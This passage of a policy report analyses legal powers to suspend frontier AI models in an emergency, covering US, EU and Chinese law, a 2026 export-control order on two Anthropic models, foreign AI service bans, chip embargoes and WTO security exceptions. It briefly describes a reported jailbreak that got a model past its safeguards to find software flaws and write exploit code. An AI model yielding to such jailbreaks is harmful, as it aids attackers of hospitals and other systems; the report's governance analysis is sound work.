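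| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after the president declares an emergency | Not if no foreigner has an interest | Only if a foreign investor, customer or supplier is involved |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Put defence orders first, allocate scarce resources and demand information | Possibly, on an untested reading | Possibly, by redirecting chips to other work |

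Export controls are the fastest tool. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. So a power that legally covers only foreigners may also cut off American users. But it has that effect only until companies can check nationality, and it doesn't give the government the right to demand a full withdrawal.

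Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The law also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a company challenging the order would probably have to argue that it was unconstitutional or clearly outside the statute. The second argument would have some support, because the Commerce Department has long treated remote use of software on someone else's server differently from sending the software abroad.

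**Emergency economic powers** require a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. Foreign gangs attacking American hospitals might well qualify, but a fault in an American model would not. The law also protects the exchange of information and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that protection when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and an AI company could argue that it also covers a chatbot's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the statute doesn't authorise tariffs. The case wasn't about AI, but it should make a president cautious about reading new powers into the law's general wording.

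The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the US president power over a domestic training run. Joe Biden's administration used it in 2023 to make companies report very large runs, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The president could perhaps also direct a data centre's chips to urgent defence work, which would interrupt their other work. But Congress wrote the law to get things made and delivered, and a court might not let the president use it to stop production. The act also limits the president's control over civilian markets, and most of its powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them. The maximum criminal penalty for breaking a priority or allocation order is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine wouldn't deter a leading AI company, though the prison term might worry its executives.

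The best existing route to a suspension that covers Americans may be through a court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can ask a federal judge to stop a practice it believes is unfair or deceptive. Without first hearing the company, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order for up to 14 days, the length of the suspension in the example. The FTC would have to show that the model was likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the model's benefits didn't outweigh it. The hospital case might meet this test, but the argument is new.

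The FTC has already sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, on 14 October, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny. In 2021, according to Perez, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Since the FTC can require a company to delete a model in that kind of case, it might persuade a judge to suspend one for other reasons.

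A narrow order would survive a legal challenge more easily than a broad one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced the ban with a second one to the same effect. The judge held it in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because his order covered only the first ban. A 14-day order about one model, with evidence about that model, avoids the first ban's weakness. A pause for every frontier developer would be much more open to the objection that it treats all of them as equally dangerous.

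The government may not need an order. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 because the administration asked it to, though Perez notes that it complied under protest. Companies that want government contracts and friendly treatment have good reasons to agree to a two-week delay. But a company can legally refuse a request, and the public may never learn why officials made it.

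### China's emergency framework

China has the most developed general system for emergencies of the three, but the part for AI is incomplete. A national standards committee has applied the four phases of the country's Emergency Response Law to generative AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the current rules and what they would add:

- **Prevention and preparedness.** Public AI services that could influence opinion must register with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. These assessments deal mostly with content, discrimination and reliability. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks too, with safety measures that a developer must have ready at each level of danger.
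- **Monitoring and early warning.** Official guidance recommends automatic monitoring of what users type and what models answer. China still lacks binding thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so officials have no agreed point at which a warning becomes serious.
- **Response and rescue.** The guidance proposes steps for each level of severity. Zhang and colleagues suggest suspending both public and internal access to critically dangerous models, but that is their proposal and not an existing duty.
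- **Recovery and reconstruction.** Developers should review how they handled the emergency. Zhang and colleagues add investigations that don't assign blame and regular practice exercises.

The first two phases need the most work. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, but much of the detail is in guidance and recommended standards. Voluntary promises have not made up for this. None of the three Chinese companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had done so, although several Western signatories had not either.

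In the 14-day example, the most direct legal ground for an order would be China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services. Article 21 lets regulators order a provider to correct a violation, and to suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Like the EU's interim power, this depends on a breach of the rules. The rules are broad, so officials could probably find one, and the Cyberspace Administration could act within hours. The company could sue the agency or ask it to reconsider, but neither would normally suspend the order.

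The Interim Measures don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. Officials would need another law or informal pressure for an internal model. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major public-security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Such limits would be a crude way to stop one model because they would also cut off everyone else in the area.

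Beijing could probably do more than its formal rules provide for. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted it at government agencies and state-owned enterprises over worries about data security. A Chinese AI company would be very unlikely to defy a clear instruction from the central government. It is less clear whether officials would accept a foreign body's finding as a reason to give one, especially if China had little influence over the process behind it.

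### What a purpose-built law would contain

A government preparing for a declaration would do better to pass an emergency law for AI than to apply existing laws to situations they weren't written for. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and other instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart.

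The most detailed proposal for a national system, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, March 2025), would have US developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model. This is a safety case limited to national security. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. For example, if a developer claimed that its model couldn't help amateurs without security training carry out cyberattacks, and one used it to break into a network, that would be an incident even if nobody was harmed.

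The developer would have to report the incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate, investigate with extensive access to the model, and require developers to fix the weaknesses it found. Ortega copies these steps from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

The definition of an incident is the best part of the plan, because it ties the trigger to what the developer promised and includes near misses. But it also gives developers a reason to make vague claims, since they would then have fewer incidents to report. The agency would need to reject weak cases before release. The plan deals with publicly deployed models, so it would need to be extended to cover the escapes of 2026. A statute based on it should also state that the agency can *order* containment, because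 a company might read "coordinate" to mean that compliance is voluntary.

Laws in other fields offer tested wording for such an order. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator go to court over an urgent danger, or issue its own order for up to 60 days if going to court isn't practicable. Aviation law is stronger. In March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect after two crashes, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban 20 months later but required specified repairs to each aircraft before it flew again. An AI law could combine a short initial order with conditions for switching the model back on.

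### Making a declaration the trigger

A national law could name an international declaration as the event that activates these powers. Under the strictest version, a developer would automatically have to suspend a model once the international body declared an emergency about it. A milder version would let a minister suspend the model for up to 14 days after a declaration, but only if the minister also found a serious danger in the country.

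American health rules have used the milder approach. A 2017 quarantine regulation gave several definitions of a "public health emergency", including WHO's declaration of a PHEIC. US officials still had to decide for themselves whether to detain anybody. Texas and Oklahoma nevertheless sued in 2023, objecting that the definition gave a foreign body power over Americans.

The objection is stronger against an automatic trigger. Voters who lose a service they rely on can vote out their government but not the members of an international panel. Rival countries might also support a declaration because it would hurt an American company. A US federal appeals court raised a similar concern in 2006, when it refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol as enforceable American law, partly because doing so would raise constitutional doubts about handing lawmaking power to an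 international body.

European judges have insisted on their own review even when the Security Council has issued a binding decision. In the *Kadi* case of 2008, the EU's top court struck down an asset freeze against a Saudi businessman whom the Council had listed as a supporter of terrorism, because he had been unable to see and answer the evidence. An AI company forced to withdraw its model because of a secret finding would make a similar complaint.

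Supporters of a trigger can reply that a parliament that writes one into law has made its own choice and can repeal it. Laws often attach consequences to events the legislature doesn't control, such as another country's declaration of war. This reasonably answers the claim that any mention of a foreign body surrenders sovereignty. It doesn't fully answer the worry about an automatic trigger, because repeal would take months and the suspension would last two weeks.

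The milder version, in which the minister must make a separate finding, keeps most of the benefit of a declaration. To save time, the law could require the minister to decide within 48 hours of a declaration and publish the reasons. The declaration could also unlock powers that would be too dangerous to leave permanently available, such as suspending a model before hearing from the company. A court could then review the minister's decision and evidence under national law, without having to judge the international body.

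Such a law should not make a declaration the only trigger. Otherwise, a government that found a dangerous model on its own territory would have to wait for foreign officials to agree, and a country that could block the declaration could also stop that government from using its power under the law.

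## What might governments do on their own after a declaration?

After a declaration, governments could block foreign AI services, cut foreigners off from their own companies' models, or stop selling AI chips abroad, even if the declaring body had recommended none of these. Governments have already done all three without a declaration. The most drastic case was a US order in June 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide. A declaration could make such measures more common by spreading alarm, or less common by giving governments milder options. Experience with disease outbreaks suggests that most governments would not go beyond the recommendations, but a large minority would.

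### A test for overreaction

People tend to call a foreign government's restriction an overreaction when it hurts them, so the word needs a test that an outsider could apply. Three questions cover most cases:

1. **Recommendation.** Does the measure go further than the declaring body advised?
2. **Evidence.** Does the government have evidence that the measure lowers the risk?
3. **Harm.** Does the measure do more harm than an available alternative that would lower the risk about as much?

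A measure that goes further than an international body's advice is an excess measure, and the government owes other countries an explanation for it. The measure is an overreaction if the government has no evidence that it works, or if a less harmful measure would have worked about as well. When no international body has given advice, only the tests of evidence and harm apply.

Suppose criminals use an American model to attack hospitals, and a declaration recommends that the developer switch off the model's ability to write exploits. A European government instead blocks the whole service within its borders. There is little reason to expect the block to stop the attacks, because criminals elsewhere can still use the model, and it does harm by taking the model away from local defenders. Suppose instead that the criminals get past two new filters, and the US government orders the developer to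 withdraw the model worldwide. That also exceeds the recommendation, but the filters have already failed and withdrawal would cut off the criminals' access.

A government can be right to act alone. China's aviation regulator had limited evidence when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the aircraft's second crash, in March 2019. The US regulator, which had certified the aircraft, still considered it safe to fly. The EU grounded it a day after China did, and the United States a day after that. Investigators later linked both crashes to the same flight-control software.

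An international AI body could be slow for similar reasons. Its members might wait for evidence that only the developer has, or the developer's home country might block a finding. Its advice could also be wrong. WHO advised against travel restrictions when it declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March anyway and had very few deaths that year, though its strict lockdown and remote location also helped.

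### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the US Commerce Department informed the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

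Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models.

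No international declaration preceded the order. No international body had found an emergency or recommended any measure, and the United States acted alone.

#### The trigger and the legal basis

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers found jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that led Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

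Officials have disputed that Amazon prompted the decision. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

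The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

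The second ground was an odd basis for an order that also covered users in Britain and Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reason to doubt that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export at all, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers. Kessler told Congress that the letter, unlike licence applications, had not needed review by other departments.

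#### The effect on allies

The order cut off allies as completely as rivals. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI with electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The EU had agreed with Anthropic only days earlier that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

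European leaders met Trump and Amodei at a G7 summit in France that month, but they did not discuss the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The allies apparently had no channel for questioning the evidence or asking for exemptions.

Businesses also had practical problems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for software that called the two models indirectly, such as through a sales platform or a coding tool. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could have come to depend on Fable within three days without choosing to.

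#### Whether the order was justified

The two sides disagreed about what had happened before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a grave weakness in the model, that the government asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). On this account the order was a last resort. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed minor, known flaws.

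Anthropic then tested the claim on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has a large stake in the results, but outsiders could repeat the tests, and the government hasn't published evidence against the findings.

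Politics made the order harder to trust. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly did not plan to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department what evidence it had, whether other models could do the same things, and whether it had first asked Anthropic to make changes voluntarily. In the same letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what would have to happen for access to return.

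Nearly 150 security experts who thought the order helped attackers signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, pointed to a precedent. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate export controls, restricted "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they also covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. Negotiators spent years getting exemptions for defenders.

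#### How access returned

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted approved organisations and their foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The approved list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). On 30 June, after 18 days, he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable's users regained access on 1 July.

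Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

The order does badly on the test for overreaction. Since there was no international recommendation, only the test's criteria on evidence and harm apply. If other models could do the same work, including a Chinese one that US export controls cannot reach, removing Fable for 18 days did little to lower the risk. A short suspension while officials checked would have been defensible, because in the first day or two they could reasonably have feared that the jailbreak exposed much more than it did. The classifier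 was a less harmful alternative that allowed the model to stay in use, and the ban on foreign employees probably kept some of the people who could have built it from working on it.

If Sacks is right, the government's best defence is that Anthropic had refused the milder alternative. Even then, export controls gave officials no obvious way to order the company to disable only the risky behaviour. A government with better emergency powers might have done less damage.

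### Bans on foreign AI services

Most governments can only block a model at home, not shut it down, because the developer is in another country. The table gives six examples, none of which followed an international declaration.

| Service and country | Main ground | Scope | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Privacy, including the lack of age checks | Everyone in Italy | 31 March to 28 April 2023 |
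| DeepSeek, Italy | Privacy | Processing of Italian users' data | From 30 January 2025, no end date |
| DeepSeek, Australia | National security | Government devices | From 4 February 2025, no end date |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Privacy | New downloads only | 15 February to 28 April 2025 |
| Grok, Indonesia | Sexualised images of people without their consent | Everyone in the country | 10 January to 1 February 2026 |
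| Grok, Malaysia | Same | Everyone in the country | 11 to 23 January 2026 |

The temporary bans served mainly to pressure the companies. In Italy, the regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. It restored the service after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their bans on Grok after its owner promised better safeguards.

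Whether the bans were overreactions depends mostly on what else the governments could have done. Other European regulators had many of the same concerns about ChatGPT but investigated without blocking it, so Italy's ban looks harsher than necessary. South Korea was more careful. It put pressure on DeepSeek by stopping new downloads of its app, but let existing users keep it. Australia's ban was narrower still. It applied only to the government's own devices, which a government has good reason to be strict about, and the public could go on using the service.

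Bans also fail to block all access. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks rose in Italy. DeepSeek's leading model was also open-weight, and American cloud companies soon offered it on their own servers. Banning the app could therefore keep users' data away from China without keeping the model out of the country.

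A national ban would help most when the danger comes from people inside the country using the service. A ban on Grok, for example, could reduce the number of abusive images that Indonesians made with it. A ban would also help if a hostile developer were collecting sensitive data, or if the service were giving its users harmful instructions. But it would do very little against a foreign gang that used a model to break into local hospitals, because the gang doesn't need access from the hospitals' country. In that case the government could do more by patching the hospitals' software and asking the model's developer to find the gang's accounts.

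### Chip embargoes

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, to keep a long-term lead rather than to respond to an AI incident. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its policy and began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). But in May it reminded exporters that they also need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

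Chinese companies could still rent the chips, because a data centre in Malaysia could buy them legally and sell computing time to a customer in China. According to BIS (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. US officials see a higher risk that chips sent to those five countries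 will end up elsewhere, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier training examples, those chips would take 38 days to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run and more than ten years for one of 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore covers rentals far too small to train a frontier model. Chips in linked data centres are counted together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

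#### What an embargo could do within weeks

A ban on new chip sales would be a poor emergency measure, because a country keeps the chips it already has. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, growing about 6% a month, then after a complete embargo lasting one month it would still have 94% of the chips it would otherwise have had. Cutting off rented chips could work much faster, since the data centre can close the customer's account.

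| Danger | Effect of stopping chip sales for 30 days | Effect of cutting off rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run on rented chips | None, unless the data centre is waiting for more | Could stop the run within hours |
| Large run on chips already in the country | None | None |
| Run that needs a shipment due this month | Could delay it | None |
| Criminals using a finished model | Almost none | Small, because they can rent elsewhere or use fewer chips |
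| Stolen or published weights | Almost none | Could limit large-scale use |
| Much larger models next year | Small, but grows if the embargo lasts | Moderate |

The November rule wouldn't meet even the fastest of these speeds. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one would "face future export restrictions". A data centre that didn't expect to need more American chips might ignore the threat. An emergency version would need a much shorter deadline and a penalty that also affects chips already in use.

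Cutting off a customer's access to rented chips would also stop its other work. A Chinese company might be using the same account to train a new model, answer users' questions and study how to make models safer. If the danger came from the training run, it would be better to suspend only that run, provided the data centre's operator could tell it apart from the other work.

#### China's countermeasures

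China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The United States also suspended, for one year, a rule that had extended its controls to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

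China's commerce ministry responded to the remote-access rule by accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security and promising countermeasures if Washington persisted, testing the truce, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But the ministry did not follow through that month. President Xi Jinping welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen on 18 November, and the two sides promised more cooperation on AI, as China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported. China then extended its suspension of the mineral ban while it waited to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

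Retaliation is therefore likely but not automatic. Xi had good reason to be patient in November, partly because he wants stable relations with Washington for the 2027 leadership congress. An embargo imposed during an AI emergency could be harder for him to overlook, especially if Chinese officials believed the United States was using the emergency to get further ahead.

### How a declaration could provoke or prevent overreaction

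Every government would learn at once from a declaration that something was seriously wrong, and ministers who had paid little attention to AI would face questions from journalists that evening. A minister who blocked a foreign service and turned out to be wrong could cite the declaration, but one who did nothing before an attack would have no such excuse. So even a careful declaration gives politicians a reason to do something visible, such as banning a foreign company's product, which eliminates few local jobs.

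The best evidence comes from Ebola. When WHO declared the West African outbreak an emergency on 8 August 2014, it advised against general bans on travel or trade. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare later checked how 196 countries had responded and found that 58, about 30%, had exceeded or disregarded WHO's travel advice. Of these, 43 had barred foreigners who had recently been in the worst-affected countries. Canada and Australia, two rich countries with good hospitals and no Ebola cases, stopped issuing visas to people from those countries.

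The count shows that a large minority of governments will take a measure even when a respected body advises against it. The declaration may not have caused the restrictions, though. Some governments had acted before August, and nobody can observe how many would have closed their borders if WHO had said nothing.

The Ebola travel bans are only partly comparable to what governments might do about AI. Barring travellers from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone did almost no harm to most countries, and those three had no real way to retaliate. Blocking a leading American model would hurt a government's own hospitals, businesses and voters, and the United States could retaliate severely. Complete bans on widely used services should therefore be rarer than the Ebola travel bans were. Bans on less popular services, or on those of a rival country, could easily be more common. Border officials could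 also stop people who might spread Ebola, but a cyberattack can come from anywhere.

A well-written declaration could reduce the pressure to impose bans. A precise description of the danger would let a minister explain why a ban wouldn't help. A list of milder measures that governments could start the same day, such as patching certain software or limiting one capability, would let the minister be seen to act without doing much harm. The declaration should also say which measures governments should avoid and why, as WHO did with travel bans. An end date and clear conditions for lifting each restriction would make it harder for temporary bans to become permanent.

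The June order shows what can happen without any of this. Officials had a worrying private report but no agreed way to judge how serious it was. Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreaks, which would score four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
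- how easily others could discover it.

If the Amazon report had included such a score, its low score for added capability would have been a good argument for a milder response. But the companies designing the scale would benefit from low scores, so governments should want independent testers to do the scoring. Officials who had already decided to make an example of a company would probably ignore the score, as they could ignore a declaration.

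### Retaliation, lost cooperation and hidden incidents

When a government goes further than a declaration recommends, it can set off a series of responses that outlasts the danger. Suppose the United States responds to a declaration by barring foreigners from a model and stopping chip sales. China retaliates by restricting mineral exports and suspending talks on AI incidents. European governments, which have also lost access to the model, become less willing to help enforce the chip controls. Within a few weeks, the countries that would have to agree on a joint pause have stopped sharing the evidence that could justify one.

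If the United States acted alone, it would lack the help of allies that control important parts of the chip supply chain. The German Marshall Fund notes that an export-control system for frontier AI would not be credible without countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might give the United States more leverage for a while but encourage its allies to depend on it less. European politicians responded to the June order by calling for European AI systems. Building them will take years, since even the EU's plan to triple its data-centre capacity would take five to seven. But an ally that succeeds will be harder to include in a future American shutdown.

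There is also a security risk. Peter Swire, a legal scholar quoted in Scientific American, argues that the United States weakens its own security if its allies' critical infrastructure is unsafe. An attacker who gets into a European bank or telephone company may then find a way into American systems.

The most lasting damage could be to reporting. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa quickly identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and reported it. Within days, dozens of countries had banned travellers from the region, against WHO's advice, and South Africa's government complained that the bans punished the country for good science. A government that remembers this might wait for more data before it reports the next variant.

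AI companies face a similar choice about whether to disclose problems. After Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak and the government heard about it, a partner company's main product was unavailable for 18 days. Researchers who find the next jailbreak may tell only the developer, and developers may be slower to invite outsiders to test their models. Governments also have an incentive to keep incidents quiet if they expect other countries to block their companies' services as soon as they admit to one.

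The prospect of foreign bans can discourage companies from reporting incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that bans would cost a company €200 million and a prompt report has a 50% chance of leading to them. Reporting then costs the company €100 million on average. If it hides the incident, it has a 20% chance of being found out, in which case the bans are certain and it also pays a penalty. Hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the penalty is more than €300 million. If a declaration with a good list of milder measures halved the chance of bans after a report, any penalty above €50 million would make reporting cheaper.

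## What rules could restrain excessive national measures?

Trade law is the main existing restraint on chip embargoes and bans on foreign AI services, but it works too slowly to stop a measure that lasts a few weeks. Its security exceptions also give governments wide discretion once an emergency exists. A formal AI emergency declaration would help a government use those exceptions if the danger involved serious tension between states. It would help much less if the danger came from criminals or a laboratory accident. A separate rule on excessive measures, modelled on Article 43 of the WHO's International Health Regulations, could fill part of the gap.

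### What an embargo or a ban would breach

Nearly every large economy belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO). One of its treaties, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), covers goods such as chips. Another, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), covers services, which probably include access to an AI model over the internet.

A chip embargo against one country would normally breach two GATT rules. Article XI forbids export bans and other export restrictions, including restrictive licensing, but allows duties and taxes. Article I requires a government to give every WTO member the best treatment it gives any country, so a rule that lets Japan buy chips freely but makes China apply for a licence would breach it too. China filed a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss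 national security.

Bans on foreign AI services are harder to judge because two of the main GATS duties, market access and national treatment (treating foreign suppliers no worse than local ones), apply only to services that a government has listed in its commitments. The EU listed computer services broadly in the 1990s, and a 2009 WTO ruling on music distribution in China suggests that old wording can cover new technology. If it covers AI, blocking an American model would probably breach the EU's market-access commitment, because in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body treated an American ban on online gambling as a quota of zero. If a comparable European model stayed online, the block would probably breach national treatment as well.

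Some measures fall mostly outside these rules. GATS protects foreign suppliers rather than foreign customers, so it hardly restricts an order like the one that cut foreigners off from Fable 5. GATS also leaves governments largely free to decide what they buy for their own use, which would help Australia defend its ban on DeepSeek on official devices.

### The security exceptions, clause by clause

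Article XXI of GATT lets a state depart from all these duties for reasons of security. Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint the full text, which has five parts:

- **Secret information, (a).** A state need not disclose information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. In an AI dispute, a government could hold back classified test results.
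- **Nuclear materials, (b)(i).** This part has almost no bearing on chips or chatbots.
- **Military supply, (b)(ii).** This covers trade in arms, and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. An embargo on chips for a military data centre fits well. An embargo on every buyer in a country fits badly, because most of them are civilian businesses.
- **War or other emergency, (b)(iii).** This covers action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". An AI declaration would matter most here.
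- **UN duties, (c).** This covers action that a state takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security.

The three parts of (b) share an opening phrase, which protects any action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Most of the legal argument is about how much those words leave to the state's own judgement.

The GATS version, Article XIV *bis*, is nearly identical, but it also requires members to inform the WTO's Council for Trade in Services "to the fullest extent possible" of their security measures and of when those measures end.

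### How WTO panels have read "emergency"

No WTO panel interpreted the security exception until *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail freight to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and Russia replied that a panel had no power to review its security decisions. The panel found that it did have that power, but it ruled in Russia's favor.

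The panel reasoned that the list in (b) would be pointless if each state could decide for itself whether its situation was on it. It concluded that a panel must check that an emergency exists and that the state acted during it. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disputes do not qualify unless they affect defence, or law and public order.

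After that, the state has considerable freedom. It decides what its essential security interests are, provided it does so in good faith and does not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely the state must explain those interests. The measure must also have a plausible connection to those interests. The state alone decides whether the measure is necessary, and the panel does not look for a less restrictive alternative.

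Russia met this test easily. The panel relied on UN General Assembly resolutions, one of which had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and on the sanctions other countries had imposed. It did not need to decide who had caused the conflict.

A state can still lose if its measure has no plausible connection to the emergency. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no connection between it and the Saudi authorities' failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

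In December 2022, two sets of rulings against the United States set a stricter standard for what counts as an emergency. The first concerned tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), the panel held that an emergency must be at least comparable in gravity to a war. It considered harm to American steelmakers a domestic matter and worldwide overcapacity not grave enough. It also counted international talks on overcapacity as evidence against an emergency. According to the WTO (2022), the panel found in the case brought by China that the United States had breached its obligations, and recommended that it change the measures.

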